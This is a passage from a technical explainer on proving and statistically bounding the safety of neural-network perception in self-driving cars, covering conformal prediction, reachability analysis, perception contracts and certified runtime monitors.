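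Distance here is the $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. Altering the image by a distance $r$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. In the worst case, the network changes its label at a flat boundary that lies straight ahead, and the share of copies with the original label falls from $p$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

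This reaches one half at $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. No other network can do worse, so the guarantee holds whatever the weights are.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.33=1.16$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change by the same amount, each can change by

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}=0.0030,$$

which is less than a single step of brightness (1/255, or 0.0039). The same radius would let one black pixel turn pure green, a distance of 1, but not white, a distance of 1.73. It therefore covers some one-pixel attacks, like the one on the traffic light, but comes nowhere near nightfall, which changes thousands of pixels by half their range or more.

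A larger batch increases the radius only a little, to 1.91 if 100,000 copies all get the same label. More noise would also increase it, but the network still has to recognise the scene, and $\sigma=0.5$ is already half the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

The method also works for distances if the median of the noisy estimates replaces the majority label, as Chiang and colleagues showed for object detectors in 2020. With $\sigma=0.5$, an alteration of size 0.25 can't move the median outside the 31st to 69th percentiles of the original estimates. If those percentiles are 39 and 41 m, the median stays between them.

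These guarantees apply to the vote or the median, not to the network itself, so a car that relied on them would have to run its network hundreds of times per frame. Randomised smoothing can extend something close to claim A to very large networks, if one accepts 99.9% confidence instead of proof. It doesn't help with claim C, because it doesn't measure how often the network is wrong on the road.

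### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces error bounds that hold with a stated probability. For example, an engineer might want a range around the estimated distance to the car ahead that contains the true distance in 90% of cases. The allowed failure rate, or miscoverage, is then $\alpha=0.1$.

1. Collect $N$ calibration cases that played no part in training, with distances measured by some other means.
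2. Compute the size of the network's error in each case.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position $k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $N=99$, this is the 90th smallest.
4. If that error is 3 m, attach ±3 m to every later estimate.

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled all 100 and set one aside. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%. This holds regardless of the network's size or quality, but a bad network gets a wide range.

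The position $k$ can't be larger than $N$, so a finite range requires

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\alpha}-1 .$$

Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 cases, and a miscoverage of $10^{-8}$ requires about 100 million. With fewer cases, the only valid range is infinitely wide.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, so some sets give lower coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures this effect on nuScenes, a public collection of real drives in Boston and Singapore. The researchers forecast where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming constant speed and heading, and used 1,000 cases to calibrate a circle around each forecast. Over 1,000 repetitions, average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave at least 90% coverage.

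Claim C requires a stated confidence, so the engineer has to allow for bad luck. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a simple correction, which is to raise the target coverage by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of an unlucky set. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the target rises from 90% to 93.4%. In the nuScenes test this widened the circle's radius from 24.0 to 26.8 m, while an exact calculation needed only 24.8 m.

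For very rare errors, the engineer can use the largest error among the $N$ calibration cases as the limit. The probability that this limit covers less than $1-\alpha$ of new cases is at most $(1-\alpha)^N$, or roughly $e^{-\alpha N}$. For 99% confidence, $N$ must be at least $4.6/\alpha$, which is 460 million cases for $\alpha=10^{-8}$.

Coverage is also an average over situations. If coverage is 100% by day and 80% at night, and 95% of driving is by day, overall coverage is 99%, but a passenger who travels only at night gets 80%. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual situation without further assumptions. An engineer can calibrate day, night and fog separately, but then each needs its own $1/\alpha-1$ cases, and the car has to detect which condition it is in.

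### From frames to hours

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. At 99% coverage, the true distance lies outside the predicted range in about 360 of them. The danger depends mainly on whether these misses are isolated or occur in consecutive frames.

In the example for claim C, the system may overlook a pedestrian in its path for more than half a second at most once in a million hours. Suppose that a pedestrian is always in view, that the network misses him in 1% of frames, and that five misses in a row count as overlooking him. If misses were independent, five in a row would have a probability of $0.01^5=10^{-10}$. At 36,000 frames an hour, this would happen about once in 280,000 hours.

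But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If the network misses a pedestrian because his coat matches the wall behind him, it will probably miss him in the next frame too. If misses come in runs of 20 frames, the same 360 misses an hour amount to 18 overlooked pedestrians. Coverage is 99% in both cases, but the rate of overlooked pedestrians differs by a factor of five million.

For the same reason, a large number of frames can be a small sample. A hundred million frames are only about 2,800 hours of video, and an engineer learns little more from 50 frames of one cyclist than from one. Consecutive frames also violate exchangeability, since a frame from a new street resembles the calibration frames less than neighbouring calibration frames resemble each other. Engineers can address both problems by treating a whole encounter or trip as one case and recording its worst error.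 The bound then applies per encounter or per trip, which is closer to what claim C requires, but the number of cases drops sharply.

The engineer also has to decide which errors count. Ordinary conformal prediction treats a range that misses the true distance by 10 cm the same as one that misses it by 30 m. It also doesn't distinguish overestimates, which delay braking, from underestimates, which may cause needless braking. The engineer could, for example, define the error to include only overestimates that are large enough to delay braking for objects in the car's path. The engineer has to fix this definition in advance, like any definition of "safety-relevant". An object that the network misses entirely must count as an infinite error, or the count will exclude the worst failures.

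### Different limits for different places

Perception errors vary from place to place, so a single limit for a whole drive has to be wide enough for the worst spot. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and calibrates a separate limit for each. For each region, it takes the largest error in that region from every recorded run and applies the quantile rule to these maxima. It splits the total allowance of 5% among the regions, so that the probability of a failure anywhere in the run is at most 5%.

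A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by mutating and recombining candidate divisions and keeping the best. It uses a separate set of runs, so the choice doesn't invalidate the calibration.

Dividing by place rather than by time step can also reduce the number of calibration runs needed. The simplest way to bound a run of 90 time steps is to split the 5% allowance equally among them. Each step then gets 0.056%, and a finite limit needs 1,799 calibration runs. Seven regions with equal shares need only 139. Geng and colleagues had 1,500 calibration runs, so the step-by-step method would have given them no finite limit. They compared their method with a stronger alternative to the step-by-step method, by Cleaveland and colleagues, which varies the limit over time but calibrates each run as a whole.

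They tested both methods on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale race car taking a corner, apparently also in simulation. They recorded 4,000 runs of each and kept half for the final test. They measured the tightness of the limits by the total size of the set of positions the vehicle could reach if its errors stayed within them. The table compares the best result by region with the best by time.

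| | Mountain Car | Race car |
|---|---|---|
| Network's input | Greyscale image, 400 × 600 pixels | 21 lidar readings |
| Network's output | Position | Heading and distance from a reference path |
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Reachable set, limits by region | 4.360 | 2.456 m² |
| Reachable set, limits by time | 5.508 | 2.469 m² |
| Reduction | 21% | 0.5% |
| Test runs within the limits, by region | 95.2% | 97.5% |
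| Test runs within the limits, by time | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Computing time, by region | 256 hours | 213 hours |
| Computing time, by time | 48 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the limits by region gave a smaller reachable set than the rival method, but this took seven regions and five times the computation. With only two regions, the set was much larger than the rival method's. For the race car, the two methods' sets were nearly the same size, but the limits by region guaranteed slightly more distance from the wall (21.0 cm instead of 19.8 cm) and held in more of the test runs.

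The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the vehicle's equations of motion, that new runs start from the same distribution of positions as the calibration runs, and that the controller stays the same. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate a change in conditions. The blur was new to the network, but the calibration runs also used blurred images, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

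A 5% allowance for a five-second run is also large, since it permits 36 failures an hour. To reduce that to one failure in a million hours, the same method would need at least 720 million calibration runs per region if one region received the whole allowance, and more if several shared it. Geng and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 runs for the race car.

### What happened on real roads

Recordings of real traffic give a better idea of how wide conformal ranges have to be. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses nuPlan, a dataset with over 1,300 hours of driving. A transformer called GameFormer forecast vehicles' paths over eight seconds, and the researchers calibrated regions around the forecasts separately for four kinds of situation. The areas below are averaged over the whole forecast.

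| Situation | Region at 80% target | Region at 95% target | Coverage at 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m² | 529 m² | 99.0% |
| Roundabouts, pick-up and drop-off areas | 41 m² | 390 m² | 96.5% |
| Lane changes | 69 m² | 657 m² | 93.7% |
| Intersections | 303 m² | 1,313 m² | 95.8% |

Coverage is close to the target, though lane changes fall short at both 95% and 90%. But the regions are too large. A region of 1,313 m² has the area of a square 36 m on a side, and a car that had to keep out of such a region around every other vehicle could hardly cross an intersection. The test also counts a forecast as correct if any one of the network's several proposed paths stays within its range. Since there is no way to tell in advance which path that will be, a planner would have to avoid all of them. Even with the smaller regions at the 80% target, Shu and colleagues consider forecasts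 at intersections reliable for only 1.1 of the eight seconds.

Forecasting is hard because other drivers can change their minds. Detecting an object that is already there should be easier, and it is closer to the pedestrian example for claim C. However, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that several earlier conformal methods put ranges only around objects the network has found, so the guarantee doesn't cover objects it missed.

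Their own study, which is still in progress, starts with the missed objects. A detector gives every candidate box a confidence score and reports the boxes above some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of misses and increases the number of false alarms. The team sets it by *conformal risk control*, a version of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of a failure rate. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$ in $n$ calibration images. The method picks the highest threshold for which

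$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Taylor and colleagues applied this rule to YOLOv8x, a general object detector, with a limit of 20% missed objects. On photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. Separate thresholds lowered the share of missed objects to about 19% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another set of real driving images, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

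A stricter budget of 10% was out of reach at any threshold, because the detector never found 11 to 18% of the objects.

A production system should do far better than this because it has several sensors and trains on driving data. Many of the missed objects were also probably small or far away. But the experiment shows a problem that better detectors will share to some degree. A detector can easily satisfy a guarantee on misses by reporting everything, so a certificate for claim C needs to limit false alarms as well as misses.

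### When the road stops resembling the sample

The clear-day threshold failed at night because the new images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*, and it is the main reason to distrust a statistical error bound for a car. Under any such shift, the guarantee no longer applies at all without some further assumption.

The effects are hard to predict. In the nuScenes study, limits calibrated on vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of those that turned, instead of the intended 90%. However, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), which also uses nuScenes, reports that limits calibrated on slow vehicles covered 99.8% of fast ones. These limits were wider than necessary but not unsafe, because fast vehicles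 mostly follow straighter paths.

The car can also cause the shift itself. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a planner drives differently once it starts using conformal ranges, and other road users react to this, so the calibration data no longer describe their behaviour. The paper proposes collecting new data with the new planner, recalibrating, and repeating until the ranges stabilise.

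Even without a distribution shift, a network can have high overall coverage and still fail on rare objects. If people pushing bicycles make up one in 100,000 calibration cases, a network can miss every one of them and still have 99.99% coverage. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle. Calibrating separately for such a group would solve the problem in theory, but 99.9% coverage would require at least 999 examples from the group, and developers would have to identify the group in advance.

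Weighted conformal prediction, one of several methods for handling distribution shift, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble current conditions. If night driving makes up 5% of the calibration cases but 50% of a taxi's driving, each night case counts ten times as much and each day case about half as much. This works when the engineer knows how the mix has changed, but it can't help with an overturned lorry if the calibration data contain none.

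*Robust* methods widen the range enough to cover any shift up to an assumed size. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this to motion planning, and its guarantee holds as long as the new distribution of errors lies within a distance $r$ of the old one. For the turning vehicles in nuScenes, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* restores the 90% coverage by widening the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m. But the engineer has to supply the size of the shift. In a related test on artificially corrupted photographs, the researchers chose a size that gave the right coverage on the mildest corruption, which a developer can't do for conditions that nobody has recorded.

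The assumption becomes almost impossible to justify for rare errors. If a fraction $\rho$ of future cases may be of a completely new kind, the robust bound stays finite only when $\rho<\alpha$. For $\alpha=10^{-8}$, the engineer would have to establish beforehand that fewer than one case in 100 million will be new, which is about as hard as bounding the errors directly.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects itself during use. After every case, it updates its working miscoverage level by

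$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a small step size and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next range wider. In the long run, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ whatever the conditions do. This suits forecasts, because the car sees a few seconds later where the cyclist went. It doesn't suit overlooked pedestrians, since a car that has overlooked someone doesn't learn of the mistake, or learns of it too late. The long-run average can also include a terrible hour in the first snow of the winter.

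Finally, a runtime monitor can watch for unfamiliar conditions and make the car slow down or stop. This is probably the most useful answer in practice, since it keeps the car within the conditions for which the bound was calibrated. It should work for thickening fog, which leaves time to react, but less well for a strange object that is in view for two seconds. It also depends on a detector that can make errors. When Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone, they couldn't reliably identify fog. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a way to get reliable uncertainty estimates from existing networks that detect objects in three dimensions, and states that no earlier approach had done this for both familiar and shifted conditions.

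### How much data claim C would take

To show with 99% confidence that a system overlooks a pedestrian at most once in a million hours, a developer needs 4.6 million hours of representative driving without such a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 6.6 million hours. The entire nuPlan dataset, with no failures, would support a limit of about one overlooked pedestrian in 280 hours.

The largest fleets have driven enough to supply the calibration data. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, which would be about 10 million hours at an average of 20 mph. A developer can also replay recorded sensor data through each new version of the network, so it doesn't have to collect the data again after every update. But the recordings lose their value as calibration data once engineers have used them to improve the network. An independent body would have to keep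 a set of recordings that the developer never sees.

Checking whether the system made errors, such as overlooking a pedestrian, is harder than collecting the miles because people can't review millions of hours of video. A larger network could review the video offline, with the advantage of seeing later frames. However, Waymo trains the networks in its cars to imitate larger ones, so both may well overlook the same people, and those errors would go uncounted. Human reviewers could check a random sample for shared errors, but finding none in 10,000 hours would only show that they occur at most about once every 2,200 hours.

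*PAC-Bayes* bounds limit the error rate on new cases using the training data alone, so they would need no separate calibration data, but they are much too loose for this purpose. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit network whose actual error rate was about 3%. Later bounds are tighter, but even a simple test that finds no errors in 100,000 held-out cases establishes a rate below 0.005% with 99% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds also assume that future cases resemble the training data, so they don't solve the problem of shift.

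Redundancy is a more promising way to reduce the amount of data needed. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose statistical tests that give an upper confidence limit on a network's error probability, which is the form claim C requires. They calculate that cameras could detect obstacles for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h with less than one hazard per ten million hours. Their design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree.

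The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If each of three detectors misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases, and a test of a few thousand cases is enough to check each detector. But if just 1% of one detector's misses have a cause that makes all three fail, such as dense fog, the combined rate is at least one in 100,000. Cars with cameras, radar and lidar have more varied sensors than a train with only cameras, which should make shared failures rarer. But a developer again needs data on very rare events to estimate how often they occur.

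A weaker version of claim C is within reach before 2030. Showing with 99% confidence that a system overlooks at most one pedestrian per 1,000 hours would take 4,600 hours of randomly sampled and carefully labelled driving in one city, with no pedestrian overlooked. A large developer could afford this, and the mathematics already exists. But a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day could meet this limit and still overlook ten pedestrians a day.

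## How a perception error becomes a driving error

Whether a car hits a pedestrian its network has overlooked depends on how long the network overlooks her and what the rest of the car does in the meantime. A bound on the error in one image therefore does not by itself bound what happens during a drive. The car can allow for some errors in advance. Others fade as it corrects its course, and some grow because they change what the camera sees next.

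### A margin for a wrong distance

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a pedestrian who is standing in its lane. The software and brakes take 0.3 s to respond, and the car then slows down at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$15\times0.3+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}=4.5+18.75=23.25\text{ m}.$$

If the network's distance estimate is never off by more than 2 m, the planner can start braking at an estimated distance of 25.25 m. In the worst case, the pedestrian is really 23.25 m away, and the car stops just in time. At the other extreme, she is 27.25 m away, and the car stops 4 m short of her.

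A missed pedestrian has no such correction, because there is no estimate to add a margin to. If the network first reports her at 15 m, the car covers 4.5 m before the brakes act and has 10.5 m left. It hits her at

$$\sqrt{15^2-2\times6\times10.5}\approx 9.9\text{ m/s},$$

or about 36 km/h. What would help is a limit on how long a miss can last. In half a second, the duration in the example for claim C, the car travels 7.5 m. If no miss lasted longer than that, the car could still stop for any pedestrian who was in view from at least 30.75 m away. The planner would then have to slow down wherever a bend or a parked van cut the view shorter.

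### When the error changes the next image

Steering shows how errors feed back. Let $d$ be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right. At each step the network estimates this distance with an error $e$, and the controller moves the car back by half the estimate:

$$d_{\text{next}}=d-\tfrac12(d+e)=\tfrac12 d-\tfrac12 e .$$

Suppose an engineer has proved that $|e|\le0.2$ for every image taken within 0.5 m of the centre. A car that starts in this strip is at most $0.25+0.1=0.35$ m from the centre after one step, so it stays in the strip and the bound still applies. The effect of each error halves with every further step, so in the long run the car stays within about 0.2 m of the centre.

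Suppose the proof covers only images taken within 0.1 m of the centre, perhaps because the engineer started from recordings of careful human drivers. After one step the car can be $0.05+0.1=0.15$ m away, where nobody has bounded the error. The network may do worse on these less familiar views, which would push the car further out. The same 0.2 m bound is enough for a guarantee in the first case but not in this one, although the network and the controller are identical.

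A real car is harder to analyse because steering changes its heading before its position, so a correction can overshoot. The steering study in CARLA replaced this feedback with a simple formula for sideways drift, but a proper proof has to follow the car's motion step by step.

### Following every possible drive at once

*Closed-loop reachability* does this for all possible drives together.

1. Start with the set of all states the car could be in, such as a range of positions, headings and speeds.
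2. Compute limits on the commands that the controller could give in any of those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute every state the car could reach before the next command.
4. Enclose the result in a simple shape that the computer can store, and repeat from step 2.

If the shapes never touch an unsafe state, such as one outside the lane, the car is safe for the whole period. Each shape has to enclose the true set of states, so it is at least as big as that set (an *over-approximation*). Each step starts from the enlarged shape that the last one produced, so the excess accumulates.

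In the lane example, a careful calculation that starts with offsets of up to 0.5 m gives limits of 0.35 m, then 0.275 m, and so on down towards 0.2 m. A careless one treats the true offset and the estimate as unrelated ranges. With the offset between −0.5 and 0.5 and the estimate between −0.7 and 0.7, it concludes that the next offset could be as large as $0.5+0.35=0.85$ m. If the limit is $r$, the next one is $1.5r+0.1$, and after ten steps the calculation allows the car to be 40 m from the lane centre. It includes drives in which the car is on the right of the lane while the network places it on the left, which the 0.2 m bound mostly rules out. (For simplicity, both calculations assume the same bound everywhere.)

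Reachability tools avoid the worst of this excess by tracking how the quantities depend on one another, using zonotopes or polynomials with an error range. They can also split the starting set into pieces, which takes more computation, but neither method removes the excess completely.

Wang and colleagues use reachability analysis to connect a network's error bound to the vehicle's behavior. They first bound how far a disturbed image can shift the network's estimate, then enter that range into a reachability tool as uncertainty about the car's state. The runway proof by Sydney Katz and colleagues similarly combined the two kinds of analysis.

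### What the reachability tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, shows how far such tools have come. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on 12 tasks in which a neural network controls a simulated machine. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They receive the machine's state directly, as at most 12 numbers, instead of camera images, so the proofs assume perfect perception.

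| Task | State variables | Controller network | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car that brakes | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 6 s | Two tools proved it for an ordinary network, four for one trained to be robust |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | Two tools proved it, a third only for a much smaller starting set |
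| Aeroplane | 12 | Not given | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | Not given | 10 s | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The car-following task is the closest to a driving product. The network receives the distance between two cars, their relative speed, its own car's speed and two settings, and outputs an acceleration every 0.1 s. The cars start 79 to 100 m apart at 30 to 32 m/s, and the front car begins to slow down. The tools had to prove that the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the network's car travels in 1.4 seconds, which totals 52 m at 30 m/s. Each tool took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, though the fastest, immrax, solved a slightly different problem in which the network updates its output continuously.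 If someone could supply a bound on the perception error, such as 2 m of distance, an engineer could add it to the network's input and repeat the calculation, so perception error wouldn't be an obstacle here.

A system with fewer state variables is not always easier to verify. CORA proved the quadrotor property, with 12 variables, in 33 seconds but failed on the docking task, with four. Simulated dockings looked stable, yet CORA's computed set "explodes over time", as it does in the careless lane calculation. Sasaki and colleagues blame the task's safety rule, which uses a nonlinear formula to tie the permitted speed to the distance from the target. The pole task is hard because the network acts every 0.02 s, so the excess can grow at each of 500 steps in ten seconds.

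Training the controller for robustness cut CORA's time on the obstacle-avoiding network from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. Yet the set of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some problems. The competition therefore gives little reason to expect closed-loop proofs for production-size networks by 2029, and claim B would also require the proofs to cover the camera.

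Some researchers want to run the calculation in the car, to check each manoeuvre before it happens. Precise methods are too slow for this, and fast ones overstate the risk so much that they can leave the car with no permitted path. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and proposes training a transformer network to predict the reachable set. This is faster, but a trained network can leave out states that the car could reach, so its predictions would need their own error bound.

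### One step that covers every step

Two older techniques from control theory avoid following the motion. A *Lyapunov function* assigns every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step, the system must approach its target. In the lane example, $V=d^2$ works because each step without perception errors cuts $V$ to a quarter. With errors of up to 0.2 m, $V$ still falls whenever the car is more than 0.2 m from the centre, so the car always returns to that strip.

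A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is zero or negative at all starting states, positive at all unsafe ones, and can't go from zero or negative to positive in a single step. Suppose a car leaves its lane when its distance $|d|$ from the lane centre reaches 0.7 m. The function $B=|d|-0.5$ is a barrier certificate, because a car within 0.5 m of the centre is within 0.35 m after the next step.

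Since the check covers one step from every permitted state, it holds for a drive of any length and no excess accumulates. Finding a suitable function and proving that it behaves as required everywhere is hard. Researchers now train neural networks as these functions and check them with verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. Results are still modest for systems with a camera in the loop. *VISION-SLS* (2026) notes that Lyapunov methods and similar approaches give guarantees mainly for linear systems with few variables, or else rely on designing the estimator and the controller separately.

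### Perception contracts

All of these proofs need an error bound for the perception network, and none exists for large networks. So Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois instead derives the largest perception error that the controller can tolerate, then tests how often the network's error stays within that limit.

They call the tolerated error a *perception contract*. Let $x$ be the true state of the car and $c$ the conditions, such as fog or low sun. The perception network produces an estimate $h(x,c)$, the controller $g$ turns an estimate into a command, and $f$ gives the car's next state. A contract $M$ assigns to each true state a set of acceptable estimates. Given a set $R$ of safe states, it has to meet two requirements:

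$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x,g(y))\in R\quad\text{for every }x\in R\text{ and }y\in M(x),$$
$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(x,c)\in M(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in R\text{ and every condition }c .$$

If both hold, a car that starts in $R$ never leaves it. The correctness requirement doesn't involve the network, so engineers can prove it with ordinary tools regardless of the network's size.

In the lane example, let $R$ be the strip within 0.5 m of the centre. The next offset is $d$ minus half the estimate, so any estimate between $2d-1$ and $2d+1$ keeps the car in the strip. At the centre, the network can be wrong by up to 1 m in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where $d=0.5$, any estimate from 0 to 2 m is acceptable, but if the network places the car even slightly left of the centre, the car leaves the strip. Engineers can therefore use a contract to see where accuracy matters, which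 they can't do with a single error figure for the whole road.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on lane keeping in a simulator, and on a robot that drives between rows of corn. Their car used LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 × 256 pixel images. They fitted straight lines to the relation between true and estimated positions, then computed the largest set of estimates around those lines that the controller could tolerate. They used a program-analysis tool on the controller's code to confirm correctness. LaneNet's estimates fell within this set of tolerable estimates more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but matched it poorly in other parts of the lane because the safety requirement left little room for error there.

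*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that lands itself using a camera, starting 2,300 m from the touchdown area, and a drone that races through gates. The paper describes the perception software in both as far beyond what verifiers can handle. Its algorithm narrows the range of conditions until it either proves safety or finds conditions that violate the requirement, such as a low sun. For a car, the same procedure could help a developer decide which weather to include in the ODD.

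### What remains statistical

The proof covers correctness. For conformance, Li, Yang and colleagues count how often the estimates fall within the contract in random samples, then apply the same square-root correction as in conformal prediction in case the samples are unrepresentative. They would need about 23,000 samples to get within one percentage point of the true rate with 99% confidence. Their algorithm also fits the contract to the same samples it counts, so a certificate would require new ones.

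The safety proof requires every estimate on the drive to be acceptable, so even a high share of acceptable estimates gives weak assurance. If 99% of estimates are acceptable and failures are independent, a run of 500 estimates has a 0.7% chance of containing no failure. If failures clustered, more runs would be free of them. A failure doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers that run.

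Mitra acknowledges this limit in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, where he describes the result as a "statistical guarantee" of whether, and to what degree, a network meets its bounds. When the article appeared in January 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it that year on an experimental aeroplane.

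A more recent study, *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), uses contracts to correct the car while it drives. It simulated a car following another on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering methods, for a total of 54 runs. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With LaneNet and a version of the object detector YOLO, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, under deliberately extreme fog and rain, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane.

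The controller doesn't know the true state on the road, so the team used the contract in reverse. A small additional network takes each estimate and outputs a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as though the most dangerous of them were real, much as the planner in the braking example assumes that the pedestrian is 2 m closer than she appears. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and on average the car took only 2.8% longer to finish.

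According to Miao and colleagues, the other 12 runs failed because the true state was missing from the proposed set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The additional network was trained on only 5,000 examples, so better figures should be possible. The results also varied greatly with the steering method. On the same roads and in the same weather, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe runs with one method, 12 with another and only six with the third. The steering method affects which positions the car gets into, and therefore which errors the network makes. A developer who measures perception errors with one steering method can't assume the figures hold for another.

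Claim C needs a limit on error size, and a contract shows how small an error has to be, so nobody has to pick that limit by judgement. The contract doesn't reduce the amount of driving needed to show that larger errors are rare. It also doesn't support claim B, because the part about the network is measured rather than proved.

### Leaving the network uncertified

Another strategy is to verify a runtime monitor instead of bounding the driving network's errors. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* presents such monitors as a promising way to protect machines that depend on learned perception. The Boeing 777 uses an older version of this idea. A sophisticated controller flies the plane, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the plane within the limits of that simpler design.

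*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, points out that a car's perception is less reliable than its controller. A monitor that checks for obstacles has to locate them. If it relies on the main perception networks, it repeats their mistakes. If it has its own perception software, that software must be simple enough to verify, and simple software easily makes errors in snow or spray.

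Chow and colleagues list three properties that a monitor should have, and argue that an ordinary one can't have all three. A *verifiable* monitor is simple enough to prove correct. An *honest* one intervenes only when there is real danger. A *sound* one prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions instead of just making them less severe. A monitor that never let the car move would be sound but not honest, because it would intervene even when there was no danger. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars have, is not sound because it may brake too late.

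Their alternative, *certified control*, requires the main software to give the monitor a bundle of sensor readings showing that each action is safe before the car takes it. Chow and colleagues also call this bundle a certificate, though it concerns one moment on the road and not the network's error in general. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so faulty software can choose which readings to include but can't invent any. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it, which may take complicated software.

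They built the system on a one-tenth-scale car. For lidar, the monitor checks that the chosen points cover the whole width and height of the lane with no large gaps. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled to it without hitting anything. The team dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the main software removed the confetti from the data. Enough points remained, so the monitor let the car continue. They then made the software wrongly remove from the data plastic cables that represented fallen branches. This left a gap in the points, so the monitor stopped the car. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software it checks.

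How much such a certificate proves depends on the sensor. The permitted gap was 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, which grows to 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance, the certificate can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. The vertical gaps are larger. The lidar on the small car, a Velodyne Puck, scans in 16 rows that are 2° apart, or about 3.4 m at 96 m, so even a car could largely fit between two rows. Newer lidars have many more rows. The certificate also covers only the lane as it is now, so it doesn't account for a child about to run out from the pavement.

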